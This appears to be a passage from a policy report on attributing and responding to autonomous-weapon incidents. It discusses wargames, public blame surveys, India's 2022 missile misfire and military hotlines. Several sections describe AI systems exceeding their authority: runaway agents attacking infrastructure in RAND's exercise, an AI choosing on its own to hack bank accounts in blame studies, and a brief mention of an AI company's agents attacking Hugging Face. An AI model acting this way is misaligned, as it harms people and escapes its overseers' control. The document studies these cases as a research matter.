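*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) restates a framework that divides the attribution of autonomous cyber operations into separate findings. Under its definitions, technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted, using evidence such as code and infrastructure. Operational attribution uses an authorisation record to identify the unit or commander who set up and activated the system. Command attribution concerns whether the authorising commander knew, or should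 have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, shows how these findings can differ. An American indictment traced it to Russian military intelligence through reused code and infrastructure, but no public record shows who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine. Malik and colleagues therefore treat the technical question as resolved and the others as undocumented.

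The separation is useful because it would stop a government from presenting proof that a system was A's as proof that A's leaders wanted the attack. But it leaves out why the machine acted, so an error and a deceptive signal could produce the same findings at every level. It also requires more proof than state responsibility does. Under Article 4, B only has to show that A's armed forces deployed the system, not which officer signed the order. The command test comes from the criminal law on commanders, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a machine may act too fast to give a commander any warning.

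The deploying state would hold the records needed for the operational and command findings. The victim state can collect code from its own servers, but any authorisation record is in the deploying state's files. The victim state would know from the framework what to request but would have no way to compel the deploying state to hand it over.

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive system of this kind. They examined such committees in six democracies and found that at most one country, the United States, has committees that could lawfully receive the notice today. Its intelligence committees could receive it only for covert action, because military cyber operations are reported to Congress in quarterly briefings. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that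 the operation is no longer under way, and Australia's cannot review particular operations.

The notice is meant to help a country's own citizens, and the public would see only a redacted summary, but it could still help a foreign victim. If a committee received the record before the incident, A's navy could not quietly rewrite it afterwards, and A could offer to let an agreed third party read it. That would be more convincing than producing a document whose date nobody can check.

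The treaty wording that Nayak and colleagues propose in the companion preprint is less promising. It would make a state responsible for harm that its autonomous system causes while acting within its authorisation. The state could avoid responsibility by showing both that its control over the system met a set standard and that the system went outside its programmed limits. This is more lenient than the present law, under which State A is responsible even for a sailor who disobeys orders. Under the proposed wording, A might not be responsible for a vessel that exceeds its programming.

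The standard of control is also shaky. Nayak and colleagues combine five scores using weights they chose themselves, and they give an imaginary well-governed system 0.91, above the passing threshold of 0.875. When they had three copies of a language model score the same system, all three scores fell between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold.

They leave the standard of proof open, but want a rule against accusations that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. Such a rule would be fair to a state facing a false accusation, but it would have forced Poland to either reveal its radar data from September 2025 or drop its legal claim that Russia sent the drones on purpose.

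## Exercises and experiments on how leaders and the public respond

If B's ministers accept that the shot was an accident, they have a legal claim to compensation but little legal justification for bombing A's port. They might still respond differently with two sailors dead and the public angry. Researchers have tried to find out how leaders and the public would react by using hypothetical crises, wargames and surveys.

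### Two predictions

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the confusion in their own ministries but see only what a rival ends up doing, so a rival's blunder can look deliberate. On this view, a government would probably assume that a malfunction in a rival's AI system had been ordered.

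The competing prediction is that leaders hold back when they don't know why a machine acted. If an autonomous vessel fires, a cabinet that doesn't want a war can truthfully say that nobody yet knows why, and use the time this gives it to look for a response other than war.

An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that when tension is high, officials are more likely to read a machine's error as a deliberate attack. Its main example is Iran Air 655, after which Ayatollah Khomeini denounced a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front. The example does little to show that machine errors escalate wars, because Iran accepted a ceasefire two weeks later and the essay blames Aegis for an identification that Fogarty traced to the crew. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects more generally that hardly anyone has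 tested claims that AI destabilises crises.

### Leys's five scenarios

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) presents five invented crises to show how such weapons might change what governments do. In the first, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians through Turkish airspace. Russia claims not to know why the battery fired and suspects its autonomous targeting system, but nobody can check. Turkey asks the United States for military action, and the American public sides with Turkey.

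Leys thinks Washington could cite the possible malfunction as a reason to call for inspections and a withdrawal of the batteries instead of striking Russian forces. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," he writes. He concedes that leaders might hold Russia responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

In the fifth scenario, an American autonomous aircraft identifies the radar of a Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and their logs, so each government accuses the other of starting it, and a wider conflict follows. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. An American autonomous submersible that has lost contact with its commanders, and so has not received word of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser. Washington has to admit that it can't call the submersibles off until it restores its satellites,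 and China leaves the talks.

In both stories nobody can establish why the first machine fired. Leys assumes that the United States wants to avoid a fight over the Turkish jet, which wasn't American, but he makes no such assumption about either government at the start of the Chinese crisis. Doubt about why a machine fired may mostly help leaders who were already looking for a reason to stop.

In the case of the sunken cruiser, China could still have good reason to leave even if it fully believed the American explanation, because the United States can't promise that the shooting is over if it can't recall its weapons.

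In the second scenario, an American F-35 fighter flies through disputed airspace over the South China Sea with four autonomous escorts. A Chinese drone comes too close, and one of the escorts rams it. Each side accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols. Leys expects such clashes to become more common and less dangerous, because no pilot dies in them. He compares the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December.

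The other two scenarios don't begin with an accident. In one, robots replace American troops in Korea, and in the other, autonomous aircraft are used in a humanitarian intervention. The Korean scenario does include a risk of accidental war. To convince South Korea that the United States would fight, Washington might program the robots to attack if enough northern troops crossed the border, and to cut off contact with American commanders at that moment. A computer glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war, and officials in Washington couldn't stop it even if they had doubts.

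### A cyberattack by an unknown attacker

In 2025, RAND simulated a crisis of this kind in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which players acted as the senior officials who advise an American president on national security.

The crisis began with a cyberattack that hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks came in from around the world. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind it. The second half of the exercise was set a week later, when they learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

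In every run, the players argued about who was responsible, because each possible culprit called for a different response and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was runaway AI agents, they thought the United States would need to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

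They looked for steps that made sense in every case, much as Poland's allies did after the drone incursion. These included strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted a quick way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was an accident.

The players also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. This is the exercise's most useful result for B's cabinet, which also has to worry about A's other vessels.

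The exercise is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 50 players, only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in a single run. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and one run had only one official among its twelve players. Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions but do not count how many players would have attacked anyone. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs and gave the players a confirmed answer after a week, which a real cabinet might never get.

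### Losing a drone and losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) begins with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The two incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, built a wargame in which only the aircraft changed. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, Katunia, an invented state in a border dispute with an American ally, uses a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard.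 The teams had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. Seven games is a tiny sample, but if three teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they lost, random assignment would have put those three in the crewed games only one time in 35.

The players' conversations help explain the difference. Players who lost a drone joked about where to bury the survivors, and one team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. On a team that lost a crew, an army colonel said "the gloves are off". Two of the teams that lost a crew wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The teams that lost a drone still worried that doing nothing would invite another attack. One planned to send fighters with the next drone and threatened force if Katunia fired again.

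Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, giving them a similar story and five possible responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

These findings don't mean that B would forgive A for the deaths its vessel caused. In Lin-Greenberg's games the machine was attacked, whereas A's vessel killed two of B's sailors. B's position is closer to that of the teams that lost a crew, all of which wanted to strike. The games also didn't test how teams respond when the cause is uncertain, since Katunia plainly fired on purpose. They fit Leys's ramming scenario much better, because the only casualty there is a drone.

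Restraint after the loss of a drone may also encourage people to attack drones, and Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame that supports this. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026) summarises a talk in which Lin-Greenberg contrasted this "moral hazard effect" with the "escalation control effect". Moral hazard is The Forge's main objection to his optimism.

In 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million American drone. President Trump ordered a strike, called it off less than an hour before it was due, and approved a cyberattack instead. Lin-Greenberg counts this as restraint, while The Forge calls it escalation and argues that Iran had misjudged how strongly the United States would react to the loss of a machine. Both readings are reasonable, since the lack of a crew seems to have mattered to Trump, who said "We had nobody in the drone", but the United States still came very close to bombing Iran.

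### Games with uncertain technology

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox journalist describes playing in a simulated war over Taiwan and links the team's decisions to American plans for swarms of cheap AI-enabled drones to help repel a Chinese invasion. 112.ua's *AI-Driven Simulation Reveals How a US-China War Over Taiwan Could Ignite* retells the opening, set in May 2026, when both sides rely on AI systems to guide military decisions. Washington announces new missiles for Taiwan, China begins large exercises, and Chinese maritime militia fire on an American helicopter without hurting anyone.

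This beginning is realistically ambiguous, since militia crews might have fired without orders from Beijing. But a player's account of one game can't establish whether AI made the crisis worse. Testing that would require comparing otherwise identical games with and without the AI, as Lin-Greenberg did with and without crews.

In a larger project, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The main aim was to compare them with language models playing the same roles. League and Dawson (2026) also address this separate question in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

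In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, reports a more troubling finding from an earlier game about cyber weapons. The players were on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to defeat the enemy or calm the crisis, when they received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that the scope and duration of its effects were unclear, but they "wished away the uncertainty" and used it. Players with little training in nuclear strategy were the most inclined to do so.

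Schneider's players were unsure about their own weapon, while B would be unsure about A's intentions. Still, the players ignored doubt when it would have denied them a way out, and Leys's American leaders would welcome doubt because it gave them one. If people treat doubt this selectively, publishing how uncertain the evidence is may restrain a cabinet less than its analysts hope.

### How people divide the blame

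Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read versions of a story in which somebody loses money when their bank account is hacked. In the basic version, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

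| Who did what | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame on human | Blame on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack, and it does | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the human to hack, and he does | 83 | 57 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, and the human chooses to hack | 92 | 25 | 94 | 25 |

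The top two rows roughly correspond to an intended act and an error. When the AI chose the crime itself, blame on the user fell by 37 points, to 50. Giving the AI its own goal as well made almost no further difference. If people judge governments the same way, B's public would still blame A for a genuine malfunction, but much less than for an intended act.

Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a human more harshly than an AI in the same role. This seems to conflict with research mentioned by Just Security, in which security experts forgave a machine's mistake less readily than a human's. But Carro and Lagnado's participants were judging a crime, and people may expect machines to make fewer mistakes than humans without thinking them more wicked.

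Another of the studies added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer learned from tests that the AI could attack banks and knowingly tolerated the risk, releasing it to beat competitors. In the other, it skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about the same in both versions, but the user's conduct also differed between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. A navy that didn't know about a fault may get less sympathy than it hopes for if it never checked for one. Adding the developer also lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

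The user's causal rating also fell, from 51 to 25, when the story divided the single AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The two groups came from separate studies, however, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the participants. A's spokesman might similarly reduce A's perceived causal role by describing the vessel's sensor, classifier and firing software separately.

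Carro and Lagnado told their participants as fact that the AI had chosen to hack. B's public would have only A's word for this, and B's government might have reasons to dispute it. The studies also covered blame but not retaliation against another country.

Surveys that use military scenarios come a little closer to this report's subject. In *AI in the Sky*, people judged an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot deciding whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk a child's life. More than 80% said the decision-maker should launch the missile, and they held the machines and the pilot to the same standard, but they distributed blame differently. Only 51% were comfortable making moral judgements about the drone. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked Americans how much blame drone operators deserve when a mistake kills civilians, and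 varied how much the machine did by itself. Leys cites research in which using autonomous weapons did not reduce the responsibility people placed on civilian and military leaders, even for a lethal malfunction.

None of these experiments described the same attack to two groups, told only one that the foreign government called it an accident, and asked both what their own government should do. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, and its results would be more useful to B's cabinet than another survey about who is to blame.

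### Early accusations and rival accounts

In Leys's scenario, governments accuse each other before anyone can examine the machines. Real governments are often just as quick. For example, two days after the drones arrived, Poland's representative said he was certain.

An early accusation makes it harder for a government to change its position, much as a public promise does. If B's prime minister calls the shot murder on the evening news, accepting later that it was a software fault will hurt her politically, however good the logs are. A is also under pressure to speak early, and may have to retract what it says, as the United States did after Flight 655.

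According to Lin-Greenberg, a government that loses a drone can keep the loss quiet or disown the aircraft, which is much harder with a dead or captured pilot. He suggests this secrecy can help, drawing on the political scientist Austin Carson's argument that governments can control escalation by keeping hostile acts out of public view. B's government couldn't hide the deaths of two sailors for long, but it could delay saying why they died.

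Two of RAND's four groups discussed how to handle the public, and at first they wanted to prevent panic. After they learned about the runaway agents, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines, because vigilantes might also wreck equipment the country needed. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks, so the government might lack a trustworthy way to communicate with the public.

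Forged recordings could do particular damage in the vessel case. A fake video of an admiral ordering the shot would seem to settle a question the logs may leave open. Whether the video was fake or genuine, A would deny that it was real. We can only guess how much this would sway a cabinet, because players in the games didn't have to choose between conflicting accounts. Katunia was clearly responsible from the start, and RAND's runaway agents gave no explanation.

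### When doubt leads to restraint and when to force

The mixed results make more sense if leaders compare the harm from two possible mistakes. B could strike A after an accident, causing harm S, or wait while A prepares a second attack, causing harm W. If p is the probability that A intended the shot, striking has the lower expected harm only when p × W is larger than (1 − p) × S, which means p is above S / (S + W).

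To use invented figures, if a mistaken strike would do four times as much harm as a mistaken delay, B should strike only when it is more than 80% sure that the shot was intended. If B fears that the next attack would cripple its navy, and so judges a mistaken delay four times as harmful as a mistaken strike, the threshold drops to 20%. B's analysts began the earlier updating example at 30%. At that estimate, B should wait in the first case and strike in the second.

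This fits what RAND's players said about further attacks, and Leys's first scenario, in which Washington loses little by waiting for an inspection of the Russian battery. B would lose less by waiting if it strengthened its own defences, which is a good reason to do so before anyone knows the cause. A could help by recalling its other vessels, even if it didn't know why one of them fired.

Deaths make the two studies harder to compare. In RAND's scenario, 26 people died in every run, so the exercise can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of anger. Lin-Greenberg varied whether anyone died but left no doubt about who fired or why. A better test would vary both deaths and doubt. Some teams would lose a crew and others a drone, and some would know the attack was deliberate while others heard a plausible claim of malfunction.

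RAND's players discussed options that their simulated staff had prepared, whereas Lin-Greenberg's teams wrote their own. His teams faced no opponent who could retaliate, which may have made strikes look easier than they would be. They also had only half an hour, which left little time to invent a diplomatic solution.

### From players to leaders in office

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much experts and ordinary people differ in their behavior in experiments. Schneider's cyber game suggests that training can matter a great deal, at least for nuclear weapons. That is a reason for caution about results from students or the general public. The same caution applies to new ministers, who may know no more about nuclear strategy than her less expert players did. Public surveys are still useful for estimating the pressure a cabinet would face.

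Military officers are better stand-ins for the people who prepare a leader's options than for the leader. Lin-Greenberg expects elected officials to give more weight to public opinion, which could make them harsher after deaths and more cautious about war. Retired officials know how such meetings work, but they don't face voters. Lin-Greenberg also warns that players may take more risks than in a real crisis because they face no consequences if the game goes badly.

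Real decisions provide a partial check on what Lin-Greenberg's players said. Trump's remark about the empty drone and Russia's conduct in 2015 both match it. Israel's 2018 strikes in Syria don't contradict it, because Israel was responding to an intruding drone, not to the loss of one of its own.

Newer exercises have recruited people in office. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In Washington, members of two House committees took part in a game on 21 July 2026 and weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Members of Congress answer to voters, but they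 don't command the armed forces.

In a crisis between the United States and China, Chinese leaders would make half of the important decisions. RAND's players advised an American president, and Lin-Greenberg's planned for American forces. The game for members of Congress did have a Chinese side, but according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, it was played by an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That training may help the agent imitate how China attacks, but the agent is a poor guide to whether Chinese leaders would believe an American president who said a machine had made a mistake.

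## India's accidental missile launch and the older tools for handling accidents

In March 2022 Pakistan's leaders faced a real version of the problem these exercises simulate. An Indian missile crashed in their country, and two days later India said it had fired the missile by accident. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they have fought three wars.

Analysts identified the missile as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It followed a route that people had loaded into it, so it was not autonomous. A human commander operates its launch vehicle, even though India calls the vehicle a Mobile Autonomous Launcher. The case is useful because Pakistan had to judge a rival's claim of malfunction when it had the wreckage but none of India's records.

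### Seven minutes on 9 March 2022

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and public clues. Pakistan's air force detected a fast object near Sirsa, in northern India, at 18:43 Pakistani time. It flew south-west for 70–80 km, turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50, 124 km inside Pakistan. It damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022).

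The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022) recalls that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn at first wrongly reported the crash of a private aircraft whose only occupant was safe. The next day a Pakistani military spokesman showed reporters a map of the missile's path, while India stayed silent. A US congressional staffer told The Caravan's writer that officials at the Indian embassy in Washington had dismissed Pakistan's claim as a fabrication. If they did, they may not have known the claim was true, just as OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

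India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March. It blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and announced an inquiry, in a statement quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

India and Pakistan also disagreed about where the missile had come from and where it was going. Indian officials said it was launched near Ambala, about 175 km from where Pakistan first detected it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they were probably right, because India has a known BrahMos base there. Pakistan thought the missile had been heading for a firing range in Rajasthan before it turned. Indian defence sources said it had followed the path it would take in a war, but that any target stored in its memory was not in danger.

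If so, the route into Pakistan stored in the missile's memory would have been part of a plan for a possible war, and would not have explained why the missile launched. It could still have misled investigators, because a stored route into Pakistan looks like an order to attack, just as a waypoint near Warsaw would in one of the drones that entered Poland.

### From a malfunction to three officers

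India soon changed its account of the cause. Less than a week after the launch, Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cited unnamed Indian sources who blamed both human and technical errors. On 23 August the air force dismissed three officers and said the missile had fired because they had not followed standard procedure.

More detail emerged only because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. In March 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the crew had left the missile's "combat connectors" attached to a junction box. According to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), the air force also said the crew had known this and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Sharma, an engineering officer, replied that the procedures did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles after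 a check. He also claimed that his superiors had changed the exercise from one missile to three without telling him.

India changed its explanation from a technical malfunction to a careless crew. Both explanations describe an accident, so the change did not make it any more likely that the launch was intended, but it did make India look unreliable. The ministry had named a cause before its inquiry had established one. It could have said that the launch was unintended and that it did not yet know why.

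India also had a commercial reason to prefer the later version. In January 2022 it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a technical fault could have hurt further exports. American naval leaders had a similar worry about Aegis after Flight 655. The finding could still be true, and the air force's account of the connectors is specific enough to be plausible. But Sharma's complaint about the procedures, if true, would put part of the blame on the people who wrote them.

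Pakistan considered neither version sufficient. On 12 March it summoned India's chargé d'affaires, and in *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022) its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained about "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint probe. After the dismissals, the ministry objected in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India was hiding systemic faults behind "the veneer of individual human error". Both statements treat India as reckless without accusing it of firing on purpose.

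Some analysts do make that accusation. Kazmi, writing for an Islamabad research institute, rules out an accident and thinks a deliberate launch most likely. An Atlantic Council article argues that Indian air force personnel might have wanted to provoke Pakistan into mobilising, or to see whether the missile could evade its air defences. It treats their failure to use the military hotline as a sign of bad motive. That failure is weak evidence, because confused or embarrassed officers might also have failed to call. A secret test of air defences would explain a single missile that hit nothing important, but so would an accident. The launch also publicly humiliated India, which was trying to sell the weapon.

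### Why Pakistan did not strike back

Pakistan showed restraint for two days before it received India's explanation, so the explanation cannot have been the reason. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists cites reports that Pakistan suspended all flights for nearly six hours and kept forward bases on alert until 14 March.

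Frank O'Donnell, a specialist in South Asian nuclear forces, suggests in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (2022) that this assessment might have considered that India fired only one missile, whereas a real attack would probably have begun with many. Pakistan would also have seen no matching troop movements and heard no unusual military communications. O'Donnell thinks Pakistani surveillance might even have shown that the missile carried no warhead, partly because he believes Pakistan identified the exact launch site. But if the missile came from Ambala, Pakistan had the site wrong and was watching less closely than he supposes.

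It is also not entirely clear what "unarmed" meant. Pakistan's spokesman called the missile "certainly unarmed" the day after the crash, when Pakistan had the wreckage. FORCE's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan* describes it as a practice version. But the Indian air force told the court that the crew had launched a "combat missile", and Bloomberg's sources said it had not armed itself because it never reached its intended destination. The missile did not explode, but Pakistan could not have been sure that it wouldn't while it was in the air.

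The accident came at a fortunate time, when a ceasefire along the disputed frontier in Kashmir had held for a year. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) adds that Pakistan was preoccupied with Afghanistan and India with China. Pakistan's spokesman publicly declined to attribute any intention to India and left India to explain. No one had died and no second missile was on its way, so Pakistan lost little by waiting. It might have responded very differently in February 2019, when the two countries were bombing each other's territory. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, thinks the result could have been catastrophic.

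A lawyer for the Indian government later agreed that the accident could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). He was defending Sharma's dismissal, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but the admission was also embarrassing for his government.

### The hotline neither side used

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, senior army officers who use it to clarify troop movements and ceasefire violations. In February 2021 they had promised to use it to resolve "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". Bloomberg's sources and Pakistani officials agree that India did not call after the launch. Stimson faults both countries because Pakistan could have called too.

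India has never given a full public explanation. According to Bloomberg, air force officials were busy shutting down the other missile systems to prevent more launches, which was sensible but should have left others free to contact Pakistan. USIP suggests that India may not have tracked the missile, in which case it might not have known at first that there was anything to report. The hotline belongs to the army, so the air force would have had to admit its mistake to the army before anyone could use the line to tell Pakistan. Since 2019 the Indian government had kept its dealings with Pakistan to a minimum, which may have discouraged officers from calling without political approval.

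The missile spent less than four minutes over Pakistan, so a call could hardly have arrived before the crash. It would have helped most in the next few hours, while Pakistani commanders were preparing a response and India knew it had not ordered an attack.

### The American call that China declined

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that, according to the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

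Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023) explains that under a 2008 hotline agreement, one government requests a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply. India took about that long to admit the BrahMos launch. The hotline equipment worked, and David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. But when the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff said they would check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, nobody answered the hotline, and officials did not talk until about 24 hours later.

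China's political system leaves little room for a general to discuss a crisis without first consulting the leadership. Chinese leaders also tend to see the hotline as a way for Americans to talk themselves out of the consequences of a provocation. If an American autonomous vessel fired on a Chinese ship and American officials called to say that nobody had ordered it, they would sound as if they were doing exactly that. The call alone would be no more convincing than the foreign ministry's statement in the vessel example.

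A hotline is meant for a caller who knows what his forces did and can order them to stop. With an autonomous system, he may not know and may be unable to stop it. The commander of A's vessel might learn about the shot from B, and might be unable to reach the other vessels, like the American officials in Leys's story of the submersibles. He could still tell B that the vessel is A's and that nobody ordered the shot, and say where the other vessels are and when he will call again. That could help B decide what to do that evening, provided someone in B's capital answers. Whether someone answers will also matter for the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026.

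### Staffed centres and the duty to report the unexplained

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem in 1987 by setting up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange messages around the clock. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how staff test the line every two hours, translate incoming messages and send them to the right agencies. Because the centers handle thousands of routine notices a year, a message can get through even when political relations are poor. The centers remained open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

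On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the crews watching Russia's early-warning radars, and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. OpenAI's email to a public inbox at Services Australia failed in much the same way, though with far less at stake.

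Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Russia's centre would have passed the Norwegian notice to the right people. That is a reasonable guess, but they concede that little public evidence shows whether the centres have prevented any escalation. Sedney's experience also suggests that a staffed line is not enough if the staff cannot get their leaders to respond.

The 1971 Accidents Measures agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each government to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident" that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* also lists a duty to notify the other side when early-warning systems detect unidentified objects, if this creates the same risk.

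The word "unexplained" is useful for autonomous systems because the duty to notify begins before anyone has found the cause. India could have met such a duty within an hour without mentioning a malfunction. "Unauthorized" works less well because A's navy authorised its vessel to fire at certain targets in a certain area, and its lawyers might conclude that the shot was authorised even though nobody wanted it. An agreement for autonomous systems would do better to require notice of events that outsiders can also observe, such as a shot or a border crossing.

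The 1971 agreement covers only nuclear incidents between two countries, so it would apply to neither a BrahMos nor A's vessel. O'Donnell has proposed that India and Pakistan agree to notify each other immediately of accidental missile launches. Such a rule would depend on the owner noticing the accident. The crew of a launcher knows at once when it misfires, but a navy might lose contact with an autonomous vessel hours before the vessel does any harm.

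### Rules for ships with officers aboard

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for their captains. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships must avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations, and those watching another ship must keep a safe distance. Ships must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. They must use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near one another.

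The two navies settled the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to naval staffs holding practical talks away from political attention. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

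Some of these rules would suit machines well. A programmer can write a minimum distance into a vessel's software, and the vessel will keep to it even when a bored or angry captain might not. Shared rules on how close to approach and how to treat jamming might have prevented the hypothetical clash between two fleets of underwater vehicles.

Other rules depend on judgement. The agreement calls for aircraft commanders to use "the greatest caution and prudence" and for surveillance ships to avoid embarrassing or endangering the ships they follow. The ordinary rules for preventing collisions are also written in general terms for experienced crews, so programmers cannot simply copy them into code. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the question of how a ship with nobody aboard would meet the requirement to keep a look-out. Cameras and radar might be enough, but investigators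 would have no witness on board to question.

An uncrewed vessel may not count as a warship. A treaty text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1974), defines a warship as a ship commanded by a commissioned officer, with a crew under naval discipline. A could give command to an officer ashore, but it would be harder to argue that a vessel with nobody aboard has a crew. If an incidents agreement uses the same definition, a government could claim that its uncrewed vessels are exempt.

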